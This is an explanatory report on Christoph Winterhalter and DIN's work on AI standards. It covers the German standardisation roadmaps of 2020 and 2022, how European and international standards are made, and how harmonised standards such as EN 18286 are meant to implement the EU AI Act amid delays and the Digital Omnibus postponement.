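# Christoph Winterhalter on AI standardisation and harmonised standards for the EU AI Act

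## Who is Christoph Winterhalter, and what does DIN do?

Christoph Winterhalter is chairman of the executive board of DIN (Deutsches Institut für Normung, the German Institute for Standardization), Germany's national standards body. A standards body brings companies, researchers, public authorities and consumer groups together to agree on technical documents, which might specify the dimensions of a screw, how to test a helmet or the terms engineers use to describe a risk. Standards bodies began working on artificial intelligence in the late 2010s. This work gained legal weight in 2024, when the European Union passed its AI Act, which sets general requirements for risky AI systems and relies on European standards for the technical detail. DIN helps write those standards. With DKE, its counterpart for electrical engineering and information technology, it also published two German roadmaps for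 AI standards, which Winterhalter co-edited.

Winterhalter and DIN argue that standards make a technology safer, build trust in it and open markets to the firms that use it. Critics doubt that private committees should decide questions that may affect people's rights. To understand this dispute, readers need to know what a standard is, who writes it and how it comes to matter in law.

### From robots to standards

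Winterhalter spent more than 20 years at ABB, a Swiss-Swedish maker of electrical equipment and industrial robots. According to DIN's *Executive Board*, he started in engineering, development and product management in Germany, Norway and the United States, then ran ABB's German robotics business. He became director of ABB's German research centre in 2010. At the end of 2013 ABB put him in charge of its worldwide business in machinery controls and automation, and in July 2016 he moved to DIN.

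Winterhalter's view of standards starts from the factory, where equipment from different makers has to work together for decades. In a 2018 column for DIN's magazine *DENKESCHÖN*, he wrote about "Industry 4.0", the German term for networked manufacturing. He argued that standards protect the heavy investment firms in Germany make in sophisticated plant, because open interfaces let new software and services connect even to machines that a company has long since written off. Building such systems takes cooperation between suppliers, customers, universities and sometimes competitors. That cooperation requires trust, which in his account depends on institutions like DIN.

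He borrowed the economics from the political economists Peter Hall and David Soskice, who contrasted "coordinated" market economies such as Germany with "liberal" ones such as the United States. In the column, Winterhalter credits coordinated economies with an advantage in process innovation and high-quality production. He leaves out the other half of Hall and Soskice's argument, that liberal economies do better at radical innovation, which may matter more for AI. He also asserts a link between standards bodies and trust without evidence. Still, the column is his fullest statement of why he thinks his institution matters, and DIN later makes the same claim about trust for AI.

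He has also held elected offices in CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) alongside his job in Berlin. The dates below come from DIN and from CEN and CENELEC's *About CEN*.

| Period | Office | Field of work |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2017 | Member of CEN's administrative board and of the ISO Council | Representing Germany |
| 2018–2021 | CEN Vice-President Policy | CEN's political and strategic goals |
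| 2018–2021 | Head of the CEN-CENELEC Task Force on China | Cooperation with the Chinese standards authority |
| 2022–2025 | ISO Vice-President Policy | Strategy and governance |
| Since January 2026 | CEN Vice-President Policy, for two years | As in 2018–2021 |
| Since January 2026 | Chair of ISO's IT Strategic Advisory Group and of the ISO/IEC Standing Committee on SMART | Moving from the sale of documents to digital services |

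These are policy offices. In his first term at CEN, he also chaired the committee that handles its international relations, according to DIN's *Winterhalter elected Vice-President Policy of CEN*. When the ISO General Assembly chose him in September 2021, he called international standards the foundation for a more sustainable and safer economy, according to DIN's *Christoph Winterhalter elected as ISO-Vice President Policy* (2021). He still leads DIN. He is at the top of DIN's organisation chart (2026) for April, and according to DIN's invitation to its general meeting (2026), he was due to report to the members on 3 June. CEN still listed him as vice-president in August 2026.

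### A private association with a public role

DIN is an association, not a ministry or an agency. It began in 1917 as a committee of German industry and published its first standard, for taper pins, the following year. No formal provision determined which body represented Germany in standardisation until 5 June 1975, when the federal government signed a contract recognising DIN as the country's responsible standards body and its representative in the European and international organisations. KAN, which represents occupational safety in German standards work, writes in *50th anniversary of the contract between DIN and the German government* (2025) that the contract is still in force. It adds that, around the time it was signed, other countries nationalised their standards bodies or bound them by legislation, while DIN remained an association with industry funding.

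According to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Vertrag zwischen der Bundesrepublik Deutschland und dem Deutschen Institut für Normung*, 2020), the contract commits DIN to consider the public interest, draft standards that legislators can refer to, and keep its procedures fair to weaker economic partners. In return, the government uses DIN standards in administration and procurement. The contract gave DIN no sovereign powers.

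Section 4 of the contract covers state requests for particular standards. DIN must give these requests priority, and the government may set a deadline after consulting DIN. Until the deadline passes, the government in principle refrains from making its own technical rule, though it can still legislate. If DIN misses the deadline, the government either grants more time or writes the rule itself, and DIN must then adapt or withdraw any standard that contradicts that rule. As of October 2020, the research service knew of no government that had used this procedure. Ministries have instead influenced DIN through seats on its presidium, its finance committee and many of its technical committees.

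The duty to the public interest has one unusual consequence, the block vote. If a German committee fails to reach consensus, it may not take a decision against the unanimous vote of any single stakeholder group. Consumer or environmental representatives can therefore stop a decision that industry wants. KAN regards this as one reason why the contract is "anything but trivial", and with good reason, since DIN treats occupational safety as a stakeholder group of its own, which no other standards organisation does. A group can use the block vote only if it is represented on the committee and its members agree.

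### How a standard comes about

*Navigating Conflict and Building Consensus* (2026), by CEN and CENELEC, defines standards as technical documents for common and repeated use, which all interested parties produce in an open and consensus-based process. Using a standard is voluntary unless two companies write it into a contract or a law requires it. Firms still have a reason to follow voluntary standards. DIN's *kurz erklärt*, a short guide to the institute, notes that following a standard does not free a firm from liability but makes it easier to prove that the firm acted correctly.

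Anyone may propose a DIN standard. A committee checks whether the field needs one, and its members draft the text. DIN then publishes the draft, anyone may comment on it online, and the committee works through the comments before DIN publishes the final version. Each standard is reviewed at least every five years, and the committee may update or withdraw it. Consensus requires the experts to agree in principle on the content, but it doesn't require unanimity. The usual international definition calls for the absence of sustained opposition on substantial points.

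More than 40,000 outside experts in 68 standards committees supply the technical content of DIN's standards, while about 600 DIN employees manage the projects. Michael Krüger, who headed the department that checks finished texts, told DIN's magazine in 2018 that his staff were responsible for an orderly process and did not act as additional experts. They check structure, contradictions and the use of auxiliary verbs, since "shall" and "should" place different demands on a manufacturer. Winterhalter describes DIN's role similarly. "We orchestrate the dialogue," he says (in German) in DIN's undated press text *Ohne Normen und Standards geht es nicht*, adding that DIN makes sure the interests of all sides receive balanced consideration.

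How balanced the result is depends on who drafts it. According to the same press text, most new standards originate in business. Christian Müller of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who worked on an early AI document at DIN, told the magazine that the real work happens in companies and laboratories, where the leading participants formulate the main lines of the text. He said the meetings in Berlin resemble moderated workshops, with about 30 people around a table. Open participation is less useful to an organisation that cannot spare anyone for months of drafting.

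The document Müller worked on was a DIN SPEC, which is easy to confuse with a full standard. A small group can finish a DIN SPEC within months because the rules don't require consensus among all interested parties. DIN checks that it doesn't conflict with existing standards and makes it available for free. It may later become the basis of a full standard. The speed is useful in a fast-moving field, but fewer people have a say in the content.

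### From a German committee to a European standard

DIN says that about 85 per cent of its projects now have an international background. CEN and CENELEC, which sit above the national bodies, write European standards, with CENELEC covering electrical engineering. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards.

The members of these organisations are national bodies, so a German company has its say through a German committee. Each "mirror committee" follows the work of a particular European or international committee. Its experts read the drafts, agree on comments and a German vote, and choose delegates to argue the German position. About 30 experts from start-ups, large companies and research formed the mirror committee for AI at DIN in January 2018. It submits German positions to JTC 21, the joint CEN-CENELEC committee for AI, and to SC 42, its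 international counterpart at ISO and IEC.

On the European side, working groups of experts write the text under a technical committee, and a Technical Board with one representative per country sits above the committees. CEN and CENELEC's (2026) training material for committee officers lists the European Commission among the board's observers, along with associations for consumers, the environment, small businesses and trade unions. Observers may speak, but the countries decide, which also limits the reach of the German block vote. A stakeholder group can use that vote to shape what Germany argues for in Brussels, but other countries can still outvote Germany there.

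The internal rules of CEN and CENELEC require every member to adopt each European standard as a national standard and to withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. These rules support the single market. If more than thirty countries each kept their own standard for the same product, a manufacturer might have to redesign or retest it for each country. National bodies can choose whether to adopt ISO and IEC standards.

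DIN tells users of its handbooks that a standard's designation shows its origin. "DIN" alone marks a national standard, "DIN EN" a European one, and "DIN EN ISO" one that applies at the national, European and international levels. A national standard can also become the basis for a European and international one. DIN's magazine gives the example of DIN EN ISO 7730, on comfortable indoor temperatures, which grew out of an older German standard. A national body that wants to shape European rules therefore has a reason to propose a well-developed text early.

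### What EU law leaves to standards

Standards matter partly because EU product law relies on them. Until the mid-1980s, the European Community tried to write technical specifications into its directives. This took years because member states had to agree on every detail, often unanimously. In May 1985, their ministers adopted a resolution on a "New Approach". Legislators would set only the essential requirements, such as protection from injury, and standards organisations would work out how products could meet them.

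For example, EU law requires manufacturers to design a machine's moving parts so that nobody is harmed by touching them. A standard, EN ISO 13857, sets how far a guard must be from a blade, given the length of a human arm, and engineers and inspectors can measure and check that distance.

In 2008 the EU revised the scheme as the New Legislative Framework, adding common rules on testing, marking and market surveillance. According to CEN and CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), public authorities set binding goals, and private organisations describe voluntary ways to reach them. Their list of regulated fields now includes AI, alongside machinery, fertilisers, cybersecurity, construction and toys.

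The Commission sends the European standards organisations a standardisation request, they write the standards, and the Commission publishes the references in the EU's Official Journal. The results are called harmonised standards, and a manufacturer who follows one gets a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. Manufacturers may also prove compliance in other ways. CEN and CENELEC (2026) count more than 3,000 harmonised standards. A 2012 EU regulation governs the procedure. Since a 2022 amendment, only national standards bodies may take the main decisions on standards the Commission has requested, which strengthened DIN and its counterparts against companies that sit directly in some European organisations. DIN reports that in 2025 its information technology committee was working on four requests, for AI, data spaces, digital product passports and cybersecurity, with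 very uneven progress.

DIN approves of the arrangement, and calls standards deregulating: the legislator supplies a framework and the users fill it in.

### Speaking for an institution

Winterhalter knows industrial automation first-hand, but he is not an AI researcher, and his published remarks on AI are short and come largely through DIN's own press office. In the undated press text, he warns that Germany must not fall behind in setting standards for new fields, and says that companies which set the course for AI now will have a role in it later. He is talking about competition there, and does not explain how a standard would make an AI system safe. Tarek Besold, then chairman of the German AI committee, made the safety argument in the 2018 magazine, where he said the committee's members wanted AI to be used safely and were creating trust through their work.

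DIN also has something to gain. It earns much of its income by selling standards, and it lobbies for public money to write more of them. Its paper *Normen und Standards*, in the German parliament's lobby register, has a section headed "Wer die Norm macht, hat den Markt" ("whoever makes the standard has the market"). There DIN asks the government to keep funding AI standards work, to treat companies' spending on standardisation as research costs eligible for subsidy, and to give researchers the same credit for a standard as for a patent or a publication.

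## Why did he want Germany to set AI standards early, and what came of it?

Winterhalter had applied much the same slogan to AI in May 2019, when DIN announced that it would draw up a roadmap for AI standards. He told German companies and researchers that "whoever wants to shape the market must define the standards", according to DIN (2019), and added, "If we don't, others will."

Winterhalter did not explain how setting standards early would help German firms, but engineers know the mechanism well. A standard fixes terms, interfaces and test methods. Firms that help write it can propose methods their own products already pass, and they learn early what customers will ask for. Latecomers may have to redesign their products. For AI, the argument also depends on buyers adopting the standard that comes first and on German firms having competitive AI products to sell under it. Winterhalter did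 not defend either assumption in the announcement.

He also argued from values. DIN wanted to make European values "the global benchmark" and compared standards to a moral compass. Winterhalter was more careful, saying "It's not standardization's job to decide what is ethical," though technical standards could help uphold ethical values. Under this division, a legislature might decide that a lending system must not discriminate, and engineers would then agree on how to test for discrimination. The two jobs are hard to separate in practice, because someone has to choose how large a difference between groups the test allows.

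DIN added that standards create trust, which matters in a field as sensitive as AI. Winterhalter spoke about safety and quality in general terms that year and was more specific about trade. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence requires standards and specifications* (2019), he described the goal at the October kick-off event as a safe and reliable framework that would ease access to the global market for German companies, especially small and medium-sized ones.

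The project was overseen by a steering group that included Winterhalter and was headed by Wolfgang Wahlster, a prominent AI researcher and chief adviser to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. DIN's *Setting the course for the AI Roadmap* (2019) lists 18 founding members of the group. Nine came from companies or business associations, including IBM, Siemens, Bosch and the association of the TÜV inspection companies. Two ministries and a think tank also had seats, but no consumer organisation or trade union did.

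### The 2020 roadmap

DIN and DKE presented their *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* with the economics ministry on 30 November 2020. About 300 experts had worked on it in seven groups, which covered basic concepts, ethics, quality and certification, IT security, industrial automation, mobility and logistics, and medicine. They identified more than 70 "needs", meaning gaps that a new or revised standard could fill. The steering group and the heads of the working groups then agreed on five main recommendations.

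Three of these recommendations were fairly ordinary standards work. The experts wanted common data models so that AI systems from different companies could exchange data, an umbrella standard for AI security, and a collection of use cases to help committees decide what to standardise next. The other two were more ambitious.

One was an "initial criticality check". The experts worried that faults in self-learning systems that decide about people, their possessions or their access to scarce resources could endanger fundamental rights. They also wanted developers in harmless fields to be left alone. A quick standardised check would therefore establish whether a system could pose such a danger, and only systems that could would need closer scrutiny. The AI Act later took a similar approach, imposing strict duties on some uses and few on most others.

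The other was a national programme called "Trusted AI". The experts found that reliable quality criteria and test procedures for AI did not exist, and proposed to develop reproducible tests that certifiers could use for properties such as robustness, performance and functional safety. DIN said in its launch announcement, *AI – Made in Germany* (2020), that the programme would give Germany the opportunity to develop the world's first AI certification scheme.

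At the launch, Winterhalter said, "Now we have to implement the recommendations for action quickly." But in the foreword, he and Wahlster conceded that quality metrics and test profiles still needed considerable research. Much of "Trusted AI" depended on tests that nobody had invented yet, so committees could not settle it quickly by choosing among known ones.

In the foreword, Winterhalter and Wahlster also claim that standards already save Germany 17 billion euros a year. They do not explain there how the figure was calculated, and it covers standards of every kind, from screws to paper sizes, so it is not evidence about AI.

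### The 2022 roadmap and the debate about risk

Work on a new edition began in January 2022, and Robert Habeck, then economics minister, received it on 9 December, according to DIN's *Standardization Roadmap AI*. More than 570 experts contributed to DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They worked on nine topics, of which three were new: financial services, energy and environment, and "sociotechnical systems", which covers how people and AI work together in an organisation. Ethics no longer had its own chapter and was covered in the one on basic concepts.

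The first of the six recommendations was a programme to assess and certify trustworthy AI across all industries. It repeated the "Trusted AI" proposal from two years earlier, which still had to be developed. The experts also asked for data quality standards, attention to humans at every stage of an AI system's life, ways to assess medical systems that keep learning after approval, methods to assure safety in mobility, and data standards and modelling techniques to make AI systems more efficient and sustainable.

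Meanwhile, the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and Habeck wrote in his greeting to readers that European standards would specify its technical implementation. In 2020 DIN had mainly offered firms a head start in the market, but now a German proposal might end up in a document that firms across Europe would use to show that they obeyed the law.

Winterhalter and Wahlster's foreword is more about the economy. Writing at a time of high energy prices and inflation, they argued that AI could relieve some of the pressure if data became easier to access. They wrote that standardisation "can also objectify the often critical public debate on AI risks", so that company decision-makers make more of the necessary investments.

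"Objectify" is probably a translation of the German *versachlichen*, to make a discussion more matter-of-fact. There is a good case for this, because people who argue about whether an AI system is "dangerous" may get further if they agree on an error rate, a way to measure it and the test conditions. A hospital considering a diagnostic system needs these details.

But the purpose given in the second half of the sentence is investment. Winterhalter and Wahlster treat public criticism as something that holds companies back, and expect sober measurement to reduce it. They don't consider that measurement might confirm the critics' fears, in which case a well-informed company should invest less. And not all worries about AI are disputes over facts. Two people can agree on how often a recruitment system wrongly rejects older applicants and still disagree on whether an employer should use it. Winterhalter's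 2019 remark that standards bodies don't decide what is ethical suggests he would accept this.

Habeck set a different emphasis a page later. He named serious reservations about control and civil rights, and described the task as minimising the risks in order to use the opportunities. A single sentence in the foreword Winterhalter signed with Wahlster is limited evidence of Winterhalter's own views, and Wahlster may have drafted it. Still, it fits Winterhalter's other statements, which mostly treat risk as a problem of quality and confidence that good engineering can solve. He says nothing in either foreword about deliberate misuse or AI systems that escape human control.

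In the foreword, Winterhalter and Wahlster wrote that other countries lead in certain applications "for a very good reason": Germany does not work on AI surveillance of civilians, and the state does not fund research on fully autonomous weapons. They also called Germany the clear leader in industrial AI, citing the agreement of colleagues in the United States and China.

### What DIN carried out

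DIN has published progress reports on both roadmaps. *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) describes progress on the 2020 edition as of February 2024. The criticality check had led to ISO/IEC 42005, then a draft international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. This assessment is broader than the quick check the experts had asked for. For "Trusted AI", DIN names a research project, *Zertifizierte KI* ("certified AI"). For the data models and the security standard, it names only the committees responsible. The use cases were included in an international technical report.

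DIN updated its report on the 2022 edition several times in 2024. The latest version, *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024), is dated 4 December and follows versions from April, July and October. These versions cover 122 needs, whereas the roadmap refers to "more than 116". The difference appears to be the six main recommendations. By December DIN had assigned 88 needs to standards committees, 14 to researchers and 9 to legislators, and had classed 5 as general remarks, which makes 116 without the six recommendations. This explanation is uncertain, however, because DIN also writes in the brochure that the recommendations are in addition to the 122.

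The table tracks the needs that DIN assigned to standards committees. The percentages are based on the most plausible reading of DIN's charts, and their steady change from one date to the next supports that reading.

| 2024 | Needs for standards committees | Met | Partly met | Under way | In preparation | Not begun | Dropped | Experts recruited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | 85 | 10% | – | 52% | 20% | 18% | – | 247 |
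| 9 July | 89 | 15% | 26% | 25% | 18% | 13% | 3% | 289 |
| 25 October | 88 | 18% | 35% | 27% | 13% | 4% | 3% | 316 |
| 4 December | 88 | 19% | 35% | 29% | 11% | 2% | 4% | 346 |

Two years after publication, committees had fully met about 17 of the 88 needs and had started on nearly all the rest. This is respectable progress, since a full standard often takes three years or more, but it falls well short of the quick implementation Winterhalter had called for. DIN itself judges which needs are met, and it counts a need as met once a suitable document exists, whether or not companies use it or AI systems become safer. It also counts international documents that other countries helped write and might well have written without a German roadmap.

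The German documents are easier to credit to the project. DIN/TS 92004 sets out a risk scheme for AI systems over their life cycle, and DIN (2023) lists it under the German AI committee's group on quality and test methods. Others cover explaining a system's output, quantifying uncertainty in machine learning, tools for testing AI, fairness in financial applications and AI in railways. Of the 13 German projects DIN lists in December 2024, 12 are DIN SPECs, so DIN gained speed largely by doing without broad consensus.

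Recruitment followed a similar pattern. Of the 346 experts, 85 joined standards committees and 261 joined looser bodies such as DIN SPEC groups and user circles. Large corporations seem to have supplied the biggest group, 109, compared with 59 from the small and medium-sized firms that Winterhalter had singled out in 2019. Cost may be part of the reason. A seat on a DIN committee costs 1,350 euros plus tax in 2026, although professors and public bodies pay nothing, according to the *Jahresbericht 2025* of DIN's information technology committee. Working time adds to the expense, since the German AI committee's four subgroups alone met 35 times in 2025.

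### Who runs the international committee

When Winterhalter warned that others would act, in one respect they already had. In 2017 ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee for information technology, created SC 42, the international committee for AI standards, and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as chair. According to ISO, Diab is due to stay until the end of 2027. ANSI, the US standards body, runs the secretariat, which schedules meetings, circulates drafts and organises votes. The secretariat has no extra vote and is supposed to be neutral, but it learns early about upcoming work and has some influence over the timetable.

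SC 42 writes general AI standards on topics such as terminology, data, trustworthiness and testing, and advises other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI in their own fields. In December 2020, just after the first German roadmap appeared, ISO counted 6 published SC 42 standards and 22 in development. By April 2026, iTeh Standards' catalogue *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* listed 45. Winterhalter was right that much was still open in 2019 and would not stay open for long. These totals don't show how much of the text came from Germany.

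A country can also set part of the agenda without being large or holding the secretariat. In April 2026 Singapore hosted the committee's plenary meeting, with more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, and presented its own proposal there for a standard on testing generative AI. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that the proposal focuses on benchmarks and on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

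Sibylle Gabler, a member of DIN's executive board, gives DIN's fullest comparison of the competing systems in KAN's *Standardisation meets global competition*. She writes that the United States relies on market-driven standards with state backing, China makes standards part of its industrial policy, and Europe relies on consensus. Gabler admits that consensus may be slower, but argues that the resulting standards fit existing law and that export markets trust them.

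She also writes that the standard that prevails is not the fastest one. This seems to conflict with Winterhalter's case for urgency and with her remark in the same article that early positions have a decisive impact in digital fields. Perhaps an early proposal sets the terms of the discussion, but a well-supported text wins in the end. If so, DIN's slow consensus process is a disadvantage at the start, which may explain why it favours DIN SPECs.

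China's activity lends the warning some support. Its national AI standards committee, also numbered SC42, drew more than 400 representatives of government agencies, companies and universities to a meeting in December 2025, according to *SAC/SC42 2nd Standards Week 2025* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. SESEC has also described an established pattern in which voluntary Chinese standards become, in practice, conditions for market entry. A German exporter may have to follow them whatever DIN achieves at ISO. Early German drafting helps only where China adopts international standards or where third countries have not yet chosen which standards to use.

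Winterhalter has dealt with both rivals. He led the European standards bodies' task force on China until 2021, and in September 2025 he warned about the treatment of standards in the EU's trade talks with the United States.

### Do early standards win markets?

Gabler illustrates Germany's influence with DIN's share of committee secretariats, which is 17.1 per cent at ISO, more than any other country's standards body, and 28.7 per cent at CEN. She adds that German exports worth over 1.5 trillion euros depend on standards in which DIN is heavily involved, and says this is no coincidence.

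The causation could also run the other way. Germany sold machines all over the world, so its manufacturers had the experts, money and motive to run committees. The secretariats also reflect decades of work in established industries. The list of those held by DIN's information technology committee in 2025 included IT security, which it has run at ISO and IEC since 1990, and the European committees for quantum technologies and digital product passports. It did not include SC 42 or its European counterpart, JTC 21. Influence also costs money. DIN could not close a funding gap that year and considered giving up the European cybersecurity secretariat, until an appeal to the German strategy forum for standardisation brought in more funds.

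Knut Blind and Luzie Kromer of the Technical University of Berlin survey organisations about standards every year. In *Indikatorenbericht 2026* (Blind and Kromer, 2026), respondents said the main benefits of formal standards were legal certainty, market access and technical compatibility. This supports part of Winterhalter's case, though they rated many benefits of standards lower than a year earlier. Large organisations took part in European and international committees more often and more intensively than small ones.

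The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. DIN and DKE pay for it, and Blind and Kromer weight the answers to match the organisations already active at DIN, which presumably value standards. Information and communications firms made up only about 2 per cent of the sample. The main problem is that the survey measures what organisations think they gain from standards, whereas Winterhalter's claim is about setting them first. Testing that claim would require comparing similar technologies in which a country did and did not move early.

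In AI, at least, market success has yet to come. Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German government plan, still lists a substantial market share for AI "Made in Germany" as a goal for 2030. If Germany reaches it, capital, computing power and skilled people will also have played a part, so it will be hard to say how much the early work on standards contributed.

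## How are European standards meant to put the AI Act into practice?

European law gives standards a role regardless of who wins the market, and the AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to them. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a number or a test. DIN and DKE backed this approach in a joint position paper on the draft Act in June 2021.

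A system can be high-risk because it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a machine, or because it serves one of the uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment or law enforcement. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. Under Articles 9 to 15, the provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, document the design, keep automatic logs, inform the organisations that use the system, and allow for human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures for how the company develops, tests and monitors its AI.

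### From a request to the Official Journal

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first standardisation request for AI in May 2023. The Act did not become law until more than a year later, so the committees began work while legislators were still changing the requirements. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a new one, C(2025) 3871, which refers to the Act's final text.

According to the European Commission's Q&A *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, the request covers ten subjects: risk management, data quality and governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

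JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Several EU officials attend its meetings as "European Counsellors". They can warn the experts early if a draft departs from the law, but they don't write the text.

A working group's completed draft goes to public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone with a stake in a CEN or CENELEC country can comment at this stage, even if they don't belong to the national standards body. The experts then work through the comments, the national bodies vote on the result, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.

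Publication alone gives a standard no special legal effect. The Commission first reviews whether the standard's content reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission adopts a decision to cite the standard in the Official Journal, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

Article 40 gives a provider who follows the standard the presumption of conformity only from that point. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the system can still challenge it but has to show that the system breaks the law.

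### A recruitment system and EN 18286

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list, so the company will need a quality management system. EN 18286, the first standard JTC 21 completed for the Act, sets out what such a system should contain. To follow it, the company might specify who can approve a new version of the software, which tests the version must pass first, and what engineers do when an employer reports that the software ranks older applicants too low.

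The company may write its own procedures instead of following EN 18286. It would have to explain why they satisfy each part of Article 17, and would have little to rely on if an authority disagreed. It could still carry out the conformity assessment itself, because the Act allows this for recruitment systems with or without standards. Providers of biometric systems, however, need an outside body to check the system unless they apply harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications in full.

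EN 18286 came out in July 2026, and the company could have started using it then. The standard would have given it a sensible list of procedures and some evidence of care, but an authority could still have decided that those procedures fell short of the law. The standard changed little legally until the Commission's citation took effect, although CEN and CENELEC wrote on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), "This standard changes everything." The citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Since then, a provider who follows the standard has been able to rely on the presumption of conformity.

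The scope of the presumption is less clear. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described it as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17, on quality management. But in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft standard, Adam Leon Smith writes that the standard is intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. A careful provider would check the Commission's decision and the annex to see which provisions they cover.

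Good procedures also don't guarantee a good product. The company could test every version, record every complaint and still sell software that treats older applicants unfairly. To show that its data and error rates are acceptable, it needs either its own evidence or other standards, most of which don't exist yet.

### Why not use the international standard?

Adopting an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, would have saved JTC 21 a lot of work. SC 42 produced it in 2023, and companies can have an outside body certify that they follow it. The Commission says it prefers to rely on international standards, but that this one's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system in the Act.

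The mismatch between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act is mostly in whose risks they address. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for organisations. A company that uses it sets its own objectives, considers what might prevent it from meeting them and decides how much risk to accept. It must also assess how its AI affects other people, but it has a lot of freedom in how it responds to the results. The AI Act regulates products and aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

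In the recruitment example, the company might decide that wrongly rejecting a few good applicants poses little risk to its business, since employers rarely find out whom they missed. Under the Act, the harm to those applicants counts even if the company never loses a customer over it. A certificate for the whole organisation is also weak evidence that a particular product meets the law.

A company that already uses ISO/IEC 42001 can still reuse some of its work. DIN's table of contents for the draft of EN 18286 lists one annex comparing the draft with ISO/IEC 42001 and another comparing it with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management.

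### How the timetable slipped

In 2024 DIN expected the standards for the Act to come out by the end of 2025, but none did. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. The Commission's new request extended the deadline only to August 2025, about two months after the request was issued, and the two bodies missed that deadline too.

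In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. JTC 21 also drew up a new schedule, with strict time limits for dealing with comments.

EN 18286 then moved fairly quickly, taking just under a year from enquiry to citation. The draft went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's later entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). DIN's German edition is dated September and costs from 149.80 euros.

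In October 2026, EN 18286 was the only standard for the Act that the Commission had cited, and the others were further behind. The table combines the Commission's ten subjects with a list of drafts from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, and the dates on the drafts.

| Subject | Standard or draft | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
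| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft of May 2026; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18283, on bias | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, on computer vision | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
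| Robustness | – | In development |
| Conformity assessment | – | In development |

The risk management standard is probably the most important one still missing, because a provider has to identify a system's dangers before deciding what to test or how much human oversight to provide. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German comment period opened on 11 September 2026. The period closed only seven weeks before the end of the year, so CEN and CENELEC are very unlikely to meet their own target for this standard.

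### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed both dates through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, is dated 8 July 2026. In its second recital, the legislators write that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

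| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as machines | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from DIN's Danish counterpart, Danish Standards, says one aim of the Omnibus was to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the requirements apply. But the new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if some standards are still missing.

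The schedule is still tight. If the risk management standard takes as long as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite it between spring and late summer 2027, depending on whether one counts from the date on the draft or from the start of the German comment period. The recruitment company would then have three to seven months to adapt its product. Larger companies can prepare by working from the drafts, but they may have to redo some of the work when the text changes.

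The postponement leaves job applicants without the Act's protections against badly designed recruitment systems for another 16 months. This lowers the level of protection in the meantime, although the legislators write that they did not want to lower it.

### Are the drafts too detailed?

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complains that the drafts are late, too detailed and too far from international standards. CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines, and the EU has changed the law partly as a result.

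The complaint about detail is harder to judge. A company wants a standard precise enough to settle what the law requires, because a vague one would leave it still arguing with the authorities. But precise procedures can be expensive, especially for a small company that has to document steps it used to handle in conversation. The draft of EN 18286 ran to about 50 pages, and a provider may eventually need a standard for each of the other subjects too.

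CEN and CENELEC reply that EN 18286 gives companies a concrete framework and a clearer way to show that they comply. Small companies benefit less from the freedom to choose a different method, because they may not be able to afford the lawyers and engineers needed to defend it.

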